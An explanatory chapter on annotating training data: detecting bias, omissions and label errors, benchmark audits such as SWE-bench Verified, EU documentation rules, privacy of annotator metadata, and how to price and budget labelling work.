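*Lens* (2026) compared three image generators in a more controlled test. All three had the same design and size (1.2 billion weights) and learned from the same 130 million pictures. One was trained on brief captions such as "a photo of a cat", one on detailed captions, and one on an equal mixture. The model trained only on detailed captions produced the best pictures. Because a model wrote the brief captions too, the test shows the value of detail but not the harm from wrong or irrelevant web captions.

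*i1* (2026) found that generators trained on long captions can do worse on short requests, which are unlike anything in their training data. Higuchi and colleagues found a similar drawback with tags. Repeating a short request several times helped, even though repetition adds no information, so part of the difficulty seems to be length itself. Having a language model expand the request first worked better. The generator trained on long captions then scored 0.73 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the user asked for. The generator trained on short captions scored well below that, with or without expansion. The choice of model to write the captions also made a substantial difference.

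Replacing every web caption with a new description may be unnecessary, and it would lose any facts in the captions that the pictures don't show, such as the name of a place. *Nucleus-Image* uses a program to score how well each caption matches its picture, keeps the captions that match well and replaces the rest. It sets the cut-off using a sample that people labelled by hand.

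## How labels and metadata expose bias, omissions and errors

The tags that help a model learn can also help people find faults in its data. Suppose each of the boiler company's 10,000 messages has a date, a region, a language and a code for the annotator who labelled it. The company can then see which customers are missing, compare how annotators labelled messages from different groups, and find individual labels to recheck.

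### Omissions: who is missing from the data

To find omissions, the company counts the messages in each group and compares the counts with the messages it expects the model to receive. We assume in the last column below that the company sets aside a random fifth of the dataset for testing.

| Group | Expected share of future messages | Share of the dataset | Urgent messages in the dataset | Urgent messages in the test set |
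|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent in winter | 45% | 12% | 200 | 40 |
| Written in Polish | 4% | 2% | 20 | 4 |
| From the islands | 3% | 1% | 10 | 2 |

The dataset has far too few winter messages, and labelling more of them would fix this. The test set also has only four urgent messages in Polish. A model that misses 30% of such messages would still catch all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so a perfect result for this group is only weak evidence that the model handles them well. The company needs more Polish messages in the test set than a random draw provides.

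The expected shares must come from outside the dataset, such as from last year's full inbox or the customer list. Even the full inbox leaves out people who always telephone, and they may start writing if the company closes its phone line.

A field that is easy to record, such as language, can be a poor substitute for the one that matters, such as country. Datasets usually state their language, but *AtlasNLP* (2026), a study of which countries language datasets represent, could not establish a country for 9,956 of 13,462 records (74%). Language is a fair guide to country for Chinese, since 89% of the Chinese records with a stated country came from China. It is a poor guide for English, since the United States, the United Kingdom and India together accounted for only about half of the records.

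Test data need their own count because developers can easily overlook missing tests, which don't lower a model's average score. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorted 30.9 billion web documents by language, region and cultural topic, and compared them with 277 tests of cultural knowledge. Bosnian, as used in Bosnia, had 3 million documents but no test specific to the region. British English had 1.33 billion documents, the most of any language-region pair, but no tests on 8 of the 14 topics.

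### Bias: comparing groups and annotators

The cheapest check for bias is to compare how often each group's messages get a particular label. In an earlier example, annotators missed 30% of the urgent messages from customers writing in a second language and none from anyone else. If these customers sent 2,000 of the messages, the counts would look like this:

| Customers | Messages | Labelled urgent | Wrong "not urgent" labels |
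|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in a second language | 2,000 | 140 (7%) | 60 of 1,860 (3.2%) |
| All others | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 0 of 7,200 (0%) |

The company can see the third column immediately. The gap between 7% and 10% is about 4.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, but it might reflect a real difference between the groups, such as newer boilers. To find out, the company has to compare error rates. Someone who can't see the original labels could relabel 200 random "not urgent" messages from each group, and would find about six errors in the first group and none in the second.

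Equal label rates don't rule out bias either. If 14.3% of the second-language messages were truly urgent and annotators missed 30% of those, both groups would have a label rate of 10%. Relabelling a small sample from each important group is therefore worthwhile even when the rates match.

Comparing annotators works best when they have labelled the same items. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, three native speakers of each of three Arabic dialects labelled the same comments for sexism, using a shared definition. In one dialect, individual annotators marked between 33.2% and 55.3% of the comments as sexist. In another, they marked between 32.4% and 36.2%. The gap in the first dialect must come from the annotators, since the comments were identical, but the rates don't show who was right.

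The boiler company can also combine the two comparisons. If one annotator produced 50 of the 60 wrong labels on second-language messages, that person needs retraining. If all the annotators produced a similar share, the guideline is the more likely cause. The company can't tell which is true if it kept only the majority label for each message, without the annotator codes.

Many projects throw this information away or never collect it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, reported nothing about their annotators' backgrounds. Most also merged the individual labels into one. Annotators' backgrounds can affect how they label hate speech, but later users of these datasets can't check whether they did.

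Correcting a model for bias before checking the labels can make the bias worse. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that methods for enforcing equal treatment can increase inequality when one group's labels are less accurate. In the boiler example, a perfect model would mark the 60 mislabelled messages as urgent, and the company would count them as false alarms. The false alarm rate would then appear to be 3.2% for second-language customers and zero for everyone else. Forcing the two rates to match would make the model ignore more emergencies reported by second-language customers.

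### Errors: labels that a trained model contradicts

Group comparisons don't identify which labels are wrong, and relabelling all 10,000 messages would double the work. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to find the most suspicious labels with an ordinary classifier:

1. Split the messages into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and use it to predict the fifth, then repeat until every message has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
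2. For each label, take the messages that carry it and average the probability that the models gave to it. Suppose the averages are 0.70 for "urgent" and 0.90 for "not urgent". These are the thresholds.
3. Give each message a likely label, which is the one whose probability reaches its threshold. If both labels qualify, choose the more probable one. If neither does, the message has no likely label.
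4. Flag the messages whose likely label differs from the annotator's.
5. Count the messages by given and likely label, and scale up the counts to include the messages without a likely label.

For example, an annotator might mark a message "not urgent" when the model gives it a 0.75 chance of being urgent. That is above the 0.70 threshold for "urgent", and the remaining 0.25 is below the 0.90 threshold for "not urgent", so the method treats "urgent" as the likely label and flags the message. If the chance of being urgent were 0.65, neither label would reach its threshold and the method would not flag the message, even though the model's best guess would still contradict the annotator.

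Separate thresholds help with rare labels, which models often predict with less confidence. If the average for "urgent" were only 0.45, the method would also flag a message marked "not urgent" with a 0.48 chance of being urgent. Comparing the label with the model's top prediction would miss this message, because both are "not urgent".

Step 5 might produce these counts for the whole dataset:

| Given label | Messages | Likely urgent | Likely not urgent | No likely label | Estimated truly urgent | Estimated truly not urgent |
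|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 900 | 510 | 30 | 360 | 850 | 50 |
| Not urgent | 9,100 | 120 | 7,160 | 1,820 | 150 | 8,950 |

Of the 540 messages marked "urgent" that have a likely label, 30 look wrong. Applying the same proportion to all 900 messages marked urgent gives 50. The estimated total is 200 wrong labels, and annotators appear to have missed 150 of 1,000 urgent messages, or 15%. The corrections for classifiers described earlier require this kind of error rate.

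The pattern of errors can also reveal faults in the labelling scheme that retraining annotators wouldn't fix. *Confident Learning* estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet had the label "projectile", a broader category that includes missiles. It also found that ImageNet had two separate categories for the same garment, the maillot.

The predictions in step 1 must come from models that weren't trained on the labels being checked, because a model eventually memorises wrong labels and its predictions then match them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, a model was trained on small photographs with 39.4% of the labels wrong. Its predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the data, but from only 0.6% after 40. Another solution is to record the model's predictions throughout training, including the early passes. In *Benchmarking noisy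 label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) found that averaging these predictions worked best in most of their tests, though no method was best in all of them.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. The earlier "no rush" example, in which annotators mislabelled 60 of 100 urgent messages, breaks this assumption. A model that has learned their habit gives these messages about a 0.4 chance of being urgent, so the method flags none of the 60 errors. If annotators had mislabelled 95 of the 100, the model would give the messages about a 0.05 chance of being urgent, and the method would flag the five correct labels as errors. *AQuA* (2023), a tool for comparing such methods, warns that they may perpetuate existing biases. Relabelling random samples from each group is therefore still necessary.

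### Error rates in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular datasets. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item, seeing both the original label and the model's suggestion. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five thought it fitted. For the two largest datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, they checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

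| Dataset | Contents | Flags checked | Confirmed wrong | Share of flags confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
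| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound recordings | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate is at least 3.3%. For ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, it is at least about 6%. These are minimums because the crowdworkers saw only flagged labels. To estimate how many errors were left unflagged, experts examined one flagged and one unflagged picture from each ImageNet category where possible. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones wrong. Since the method had left 89% of the pictures unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues put the total error rate closer to 20%. The 20% estimate depends heavily on what counts as an error,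 because both labels fitted the picture in more than half of the errors among unflagged pictures.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, the model that best matched the original labels fell from first place to 29th when the researchers scored it against the corrected ones, while a much smaller model rose from last place to first. This fits the earlier warning that a test can reward models for learning annotators' mistakes. Part of the reversal, though, may come from how the researchers chose the pictures. The suggested corrections came from ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, which favours models that make similar predictions. The new top model belongs to the same family.

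Tests that require expertise can have far more errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked 375 items from two datasets for translating English into formal logic and found annotation errors in about 42% of them. Correcting the errors raised the scores of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 points.

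### Why flagged labels need a human check

On average, crowdworkers confirmed only 51% of the flagged labels in the ten datasets as wrong. Deleting every flagged item would therefore discard almost as many correct labels as wrong ones. At that rate, deleting the 150 messages flagged in the boiler example would remove about 77 errors and 73 correct labels.

The 73 messages, though a small part of the 10,000, would be unusual ones. Northcutt and colleagues found that false flags included a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, correctly labelled "airplane", and a close-up of part of a sewing machine. The boiler company's equivalents, which are the examples its model most needs, would be emergencies described in unexpected words, such as "No rush, but my father is 86 and the house is getting cold".

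Replacing the labels automatically would be even riskier. On ImageNet, a majority of crowdworkers chose the model's suggestion over the original label for only 1,428 of the 5,440 flagged pictures, or 26%. In the other cases the original label was right, both labels fitted, neither did, or the workers couldn't agree.

Automatic deletion also inflates the score on a test set. Suppose all 2,000 test labels are correct and a model gets 100 messages wrong. If the company deletes 40 of those messages because the model contradicts their labels, accuracy rises from 95% to 96.9%, although the model hasn't changed. Agreement among several models can't replace a human check. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the answer key. A model with access to authoritative sources found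 the key wrong in only 23.8% of the cases it checked, and people who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 46.

The share of flags confirmed ranged from 15% to 90%, so the 51% figure doesn't hold in every case. Across 11 sets of labels with error rates from about 5% to about 60%, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels* found that an average of 85% of confident learning's flags were right. The paper's own method had a precision of 94%, and retraining without the items it flagged raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Automatically deleting flagged items from training data can therefore help when a large share of the labels are wrong and the checks are precise.

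Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, got the opposite result. They labelled 870,514 apps by whether each was still in the store at a later date. They wanted to predict removals for breaking the rules, but the labels were an imperfect guide to this because some developers withdraw their own apps and some rule-breaking apps stay in the store. They tried three methods of detecting mislabelled apps. Deleting the flagged apps never improved the model, and it performed worse as more were deleted. But the test labels had the same flaw as the training labels, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model had become better at predicting rule-breaking.

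The safest approach for the boiler company is to have people read the 150 flagged messages and relabel any that are wrong. At a minute each, this takes two and a half hours. They should also read a random sample of unflagged messages, because the method misses some errors. If nobody can settle the right label for a training message, the company can drop the label and keep the text for methods that learn from unlabelled data, an option Pickler and colleagues describe.

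### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Software tests used as answer keys also contain errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the faulty ones.

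OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems, and another team verified any issue they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

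The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Problems whose tests reject correct solutions look hard, so these problems were more likely to enter the sample. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because the other 362 weren't audited. The selection would also tend to miss tests that are too lenient, because a model passes those easily.

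Even 82 faulty problems matter a great deal when the best score at the time, 80.9%, left about 95 problems unsolved. OpenAI also found that leading models could recall some of the problems or their published solutions from training, and that one model had solved 31 problems the auditors considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

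OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro as possibly faulty. Five engineers reviewed each of these and judged 249 faulty, or 34.1% of the whole set. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the number at 200. The audit began with every public problem instead of only the ones a model had failed, and it did find lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

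### Dataset documentation and Article 10

All of these checks depend on keeping records. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, how its makers selected and labelled the items, what they changed afterwards and what the data leave out. It should accompany the individual records, because a general description can't show which labels are wrong.

| Record | Check that it makes possible |
|---|---|
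| Date, region and language of each message | Comparing the dataset with future messages |
| Annotator code and every original label | Comparing annotators, including on particular groups |
| Version of the guidelines | Finding labels made under a rule that later changed |
| Source of the item and its label | Tracing errors copied from another dataset |
| Corrections, with reasons | Distinguishing a repaired label from an untouched one |

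The fourth record matters because datasets often reuse each other's labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappeared in later tests, sometimes in many variants. A correction to the original doesn't reach these copies unless their makers recorded where the items came from.

Documentation will become a legal duty for some AI systems in the European Union. The AI Act places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers of these systems must manage annotation, labelling and cleaning in a way that suits the system's purpose. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure and identify gaps in the data. They must check for biases that could harm health, safety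 or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

Article 10 requires datasets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors", but it doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum level of agreement between annotators. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. A company that can't count its data by region would find this hard to demonstrate.

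The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the documents that developers must prepare. These include, where relevant, datasheets describing where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned. The documents must also give the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues argue that earlier templates didn't fully meet the AI Act's requirements, and they offer free templates for data, models and applications.

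Article 10 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The boiler company's message sorter is probably not high-risk, so the company would use Article 10 only as a checklist.

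### The privacy cost of recording sensitive attributes

A company can't compare error rates by ethnicity or disability without knowing who belongs to each group, but a file that contains this information can leak or serve another purpose. The same regulation addresses this conflict in a new Article 4a. It lets developers of high-risk systems use especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if six conditions hold:

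- No other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
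- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Developers and users of other AI systems are allowed to do the same where bias could seriously affect people, but they aren't required to. Because of the deletion rule, the company can't repeat the comparison next year with the same records. It would have to keep the group totals and collect new data for the next check.

Metadata about annotators can also compromise their privacy. According to *Beyond Consensus*, the makers of IndoToxic2024, an Indonesian dataset of toxic language, recorded annotators' religion, disability, ethnicity, presidential vote and whether they were LGBTQ+. Removing names gives little protection in a small team. Two genders, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so many annotators in a team of 40 would have a combination that no one else shares. Publishing totals for broad groups is safer than attaching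 a profile to every label.

Collecting such data properly takes effort. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* found that only four of 27 earlier sets of pictures of people mentioned consent. The makers of seven well-known sets had withdrawn them. Guessing people's ethnicity from photographs or names avoids asking them, but it adds a source of error to the comparison and still creates a sensitive record.

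An outside auditor can run some checks without receiving the data. With the method in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels*, the owner runs the model and sends the auditor a few numbers per item (eight for a task with two labels), and the auditor uses them to work out which labels look wrong. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the original pictures from these numbers, they got no closer than an average picture of the category. They tested this on images, though, and the method doesn't compare groups.

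Recording the date, region, language and annotator code of each message would expose most of the faults in this section's examples, and those details reveal relatively little about anyone. The boiler company has a weaker case for recording on every message whether the customer is disabled. If it suspects that the model fails disabled customers, it could ask a few hundred volunteers for permission to use their messages, compare the model's error rates for disabled and other customers, and then delete the personal details.

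## What annotation costs and how to spend a labelling budget

Every safeguard described so far, from pilots to relabelling, adds to the cost of a dataset. The boiler company should compare vendors by the price of an accepted label, meaning one that has passed all the project's checks. A vendor that charges little for raw labels may leave the checking to the buyer.

Suppose a vendor charges the company $0.10 a label. With invented figures, the price might break down like this:

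| Part of the price | How it arises | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 15 seconds at $12 an hour | $0.050 |
| Review | One label in five, 10 seconds each at $18 an hour | $0.010 |
| Rework | One label in ten done again | $0.005 |
| Management | Two hours at $25 an hour, spread over 10,000 labels | $0.005 |
| Vendor margin | 30% of the price | $0.030 |
| Total | | $0.100 |

Labelling each message three times triples the cost to $0.30 per accepted answer. Unclear guidelines raise the cost of rework. If annotators had to redo half the labels, the price per label would rise to about $0.13 at the same margin.

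The quote doesn't include the company's own time. If an employee who costs $1,500 a week spends one week on the guidelines and pilot, that adds $0.15 to each of the 10,000 messages, more than the price of the label. Over a million messages, the same week would add $0.0015 each. A small project therefore gains little by negotiating the price of a label.

### Where buyers' money goes at Mercor

Few vendors' accounts are public, but some of Mercor's have come out. The company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including what Mercor passes on to its contractors. The contractors' share was about two-thirds, or roughly $410 million, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*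 (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. It expects the rise to come from growth and a different mix of business, which probably means selling more products that need fewer hours of expert work.

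The larger figures in the news are annualised, which usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, such figures far exceed actual sales. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, which corresponds to about $167 million in one month. Monthly revenue averaged $102 million in the first half of the year. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile for investors, estimates annualised revenue of $3 billion at the end of October.

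Growth also explains why reports of Mercor's daily payments to contractors differ. Two-thirds of first-half revenue is about $2.3 million a day. Applying Sacra's range of 60% to 70% to its October revenue estimate gives $4.9 million to $5.8 million a day.

Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Those salaries presumably exclude payments to contractors, so Mercor may still spend more on human work than on computing.

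### Prices from simple tags to expert tasks

Most recent published figures are for expert work, so a simple tag is easiest to price from the time it takes. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 report in The Verge, says the vendor Surge AI pays around $30 an hour. At that rate, a 15-second tag costs 12.5 cents in labour. If the vendor keeps a third of the price, the buyer pays about 19 cents.

Experts cost several times as much per hour, and their tasks take far longer. Mercor's contractors earn more than $85 an hour on average, according to Sacra. According to ForkLog's *Office AI*, nearly a tenth of contractors at Labelbox, another supplier, earned more than $120 an hour in 2025, and the company expected rates for top experts to reach $150 to $250 within 18 months. Rubric writers told The Verge that spending ten hours or more on one rubric is not unusual. Copies of websites for AI agents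 to practise on cost about $20,000 each in January 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

| Work | Basis for the price | Approximate price to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tag | 15 seconds at $30 an hour | $0.19 |
| Expert's hour | Average pay at Mercor | $130 |
| Senior expert's hour | Top tenth at Labelbox | $180 or more |
| Rubric | Ten hours at $30 to $85 an hour | $450 to $1,300 |
| Copy of a website | Reported price | $20,000 |

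All but the last row assume that workers receive two-thirds of the price, as at Mercor. Other vendors may keep more or less.

The website's cost per task falls as the buyer uses it for more tasks. Barber and Denain note that one simulated program can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, $20,000 adds $100 to each, not counting the cost of writing the instructions and graders. Coding environments more often support a single task, but they are relatively cheap to set up.

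Buyers of training tasks also have to consider the computing each task will use. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million. That comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. If one task in five is faulty, the faults waste an average of $480 of computing per task, so a buyer could reasonably pay up to $480 more per task for tasks without faults.

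Mechanize sells such tasks, and its assumptions favour high prices. The 500,000-token figure is a trend projected a year ahead, and a developer running its own model may pay less than $15 per million tokens. At $5, the reasonable premium falls to $160. But the calculation leaves out the harm a faulty grader does by rewarding the wrong behaviour, which could cost more than the computing.

### One label, a vote or an expert

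Suppose the boiler company's annotators charge $0.10 a label and are right 80% of the time. Labelling each of the 10,000 messages once costs $1,000 and leaves 2,000 errors.

The company could instead collect two labels for each message and ask for a third only when they differ. Two annotators differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The company would therefore buy 20,000 labels and then another 3,200, for $2,320. This leaves the same 1,040 errors as buying three labels for every message and taking the majority, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree, and it costs $680 less.

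Experts who charge $0.50 and are right 95% of the time would cost $5,000 and leave 500 errors.

| Plan | Cost | Errors left | Cost of each further error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | $1,000 | 2,000 | – |
| Two labels, with a third on disagreement | $2,320 | 1,040 | $1,320 / 960 ≈ $1.38 |
| One expert label | $5,000 | 500 | $2,680 / 540 ≈ $4.96 |

The company should buy one label per message if a wrong label costs it less than $1.38. The vote is the best of the three plans between $1.38 and $4.96, and experts are best above $4.96. At $3 an error, for example, the total cost of labels and remaining errors is $7,000 with single labels, $5,440 with the vote and $6,500 with experts. Five ordinary labels per message would cost as much as the experts and leave about 580 errors.

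A mixed plan may do better. Two ordinary annotators label every message, and an expert decides the 3,200 on which they differ. The annotators cost $2,000 and the expert $1,600, for a total of $3,600. The two annotators agree on a wrong answer for 400 messages, and the expert gets 160 of the disputed ones wrong, which leaves 560 errors. The mixed plan is a better choice than the vote if each error costs more than $2.67. Sending every message to an expert is worth the money only if each error costs more than about $23.

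Disputed messages are probably harder than average, though. If the expert gets only 85% of them right, 880 errors remain and the mixed plan is never the best choice. The company should therefore use its pilot to measure how accurate experts are on disputed messages.

Voting is less useful when annotators make the same errors. In the earlier example, where half of each annotator's errors came from a wrong rule, the vote would cost about $2,180 and leave about 1,310 errors. It would then be worth buying only if each remaining error cost more than $1.70. Experts would be worth hiring if each error cost more than about $3.50, as long as they didn't follow the same wrong rule.

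A missed emergency also counts the same as a false alarm in these totals. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on both kinds of message. Single labels then miss 200 urgent messages and wrongly mark 1,800 others urgent. The company could ask for second and third opinions only on messages that the first annotator marked urgent. That costs $1,420 and leaves 880 errors, both less than with the full vote. But 232 of those errors are missed emergencies, compared with 104 after the full vote.

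The cost of a wrong label is harder to estimate than the price paid for it. One way to estimate it is to take a small set of carefully made labels, corrupt some on purpose, and measure how much worse the trained model becomes. If removing 500 errors would let the model catch ten more emergencies a year, and each missed emergency costs the company $200, then each error costs $4 a year.

For the reasons given earlier, an error will probably do more harm in the test data than in the training data. The company could therefore buy single labels for 8,000 training messages and expert labels for 2,000 test messages, for a total of $1,800.

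### More messages or more labels per message

In the example so far, the company has had exactly 10,000 messages to label. If it has a large backlog, it can spend the same money on labelling more messages instead of checking each label.

The guarantee from Diochnos described earlier implies that *n* messages whose labels are randomly wrong at a rate *a* are about as useful as *n*(1 − 2*a*)² perfectly labelled ones.

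| Plan | Messages labelled for $1,000 | Error rate | Equivalent number of perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Two labels, with a third on disagreement | 4,310 | 10.4% | 2,700 |
| One expert label | 2,000 | 5% | 1,620 |

Single labels are by far the best value when messages are free. If the company also has to pay for each message, for example to remove customers' names, more careful labelling becomes worthwhile. By the same formula, the vote becomes better value than single labels once a message costs about 8 cents to obtain, and experts become better value than the vote at about 69 cents. A medical scan costs far more than 69 cents to obtain, which is a good reason to have specialists label it.

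Khan and Misri's customer-support experiment partly supports this. Their full dataset with 20% random errors produced a more accurate model than a clean fifth of the data, and the two would cost the same if a clean label cost five times as much as an ordinary one. The full dataset lost this advantage when every wrong label was the answer most easily confused with the correct one.

The company still needs several labels on some messages so that it can build soft labels, produce a reliable test set and estimate its annotators' error rates by comparing their answers.

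### Letting the model choose what to label

Active learning tries to get more from each label by using the model to select which messages people label. The company labels a small random batch and trains a model on it. People then label the messages the model is least certain about, and the cycle repeats. Labelling a message that the model already gives a 0.01 chance of being urgent would probably improve the model little. But people often find the uncertain messages hard too, so their labels may be wrong more often than average.

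Most research on active learning with unreliable annotators has simulated them with other models. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) used real annotators. The researchers took 3,000 texts from each of three datasets and hired nine or ten freelancers on Upwork to label each set. Workers could decline to label a text.

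The researchers then compared eight ways to spend a budget over ten rounds. Four methods chose only the texts and assigned annotators at random. Two, CEAL and ImpOr, chose one annotator for each text, weighing accuracy against price. The other two, ActiveLab and Incremental, could send a text to several annotators. Every method started with 500 correctly labelled texts, and the researchers tested the resulting models on 10,000 other texts.

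| Dataset | Average annotator accuracy | Texts every annotator got wrong | Texts every annotator got right | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 74% | 89 | 272 | ActiveLab, Incremental, ImpOr |
| Financial complaints | 79% | 36 | 671 | ActiveLab |
| Film plots | 56% | 16 | 19 | Incremental |

The two methods that collected several labels tended to do better than the two that looked for the best annotator. No method was consistently best. ImpOr, for example, was among the best on news articles but the worst on film plots. On news articles, even choosing texts and annotators at random did not do significantly worse than the top three methods.

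Totakura and colleagues conclude that giving a text to several annotators is probably better than searching for the best annotator. That conclusion depends partly on their prices. They charged 1 unit for a label from the least accurate annotator and up to 10 for one from the most accurate, so relying on good annotators used up the budget quickly. The experiment also didn't isolate the choice between a second label and a new text, because the methods also chose texts differently. With 84 comparisons between pairs of methods, about four would look significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good.

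The 89 news articles that everyone got wrong show that redundancy has limits. If ten annotators made independent errors at these rates, they would almost never all be wrong about the same article. Either the articles misled everyone or the reference labels were wrong, and an eleventh vote would not help in either case.

More labels hardly improved the news model once it had 500 correct ones, although they did help when it started with only 50 or 100. The boiler company should therefore buy labels in batches, test the model after each batch, and stop buying when the score stops rising.

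A method that needs fewer labels doesn't necessarily save time. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews research on outlining objects in images, where people correct a model's outlines while it learns. In one study, an annotator who corrected the model between images drew 167 objects by hand instead of 663, but these counts don't measure how long the work took. In another, two annotators spent equal time correcting a model's outlines and drawing full ones. The resulting models were about equally good (*R*² values of 0.80 and 0.75), and the difference could be due to chance.

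A model's help does sometimes save time. Sporring also describes a physician who outlined 933 hearts with a model's help. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. The company should time its annotators before assuming that half as many labels will cost half as much, especially if the model sends them only the difficult messages.

### Does labelling cost more than computing?

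Labelling cost an estimated 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024, according to Zhu and Kang's 2025 paper, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They divided the estimated total revenue of the main labelling vendors, including Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, by the computing cost of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

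The first premise is that vendors' revenue equals what model developers paid for labels. But that revenue includes other income, because Scale also sells applications and works for governments. Early in 2024 Scale also asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, so some of the same money may appear in both companies' revenue. The premise also leaves out what developers spent on their own annotators and probably many small vendors. These errors partly cancel, and they are unlikely to change the result as much as the next premise does.

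Zhu and Kang counted only each model's final training run, as they state in a footnote. Before that run, a developer pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

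Vendors' revenue, by contrast, includes labels for experiments, tests and models that were never released, so a fair comparison has to cover the same activities on both sides. If final runs made up 9.6% of all the computing in Zhu and Kang's estimate, their ratio of 3.1 would fall to 0.30. It would be 0.38 with Z.ai's share and 0.70 with MiniMax's.

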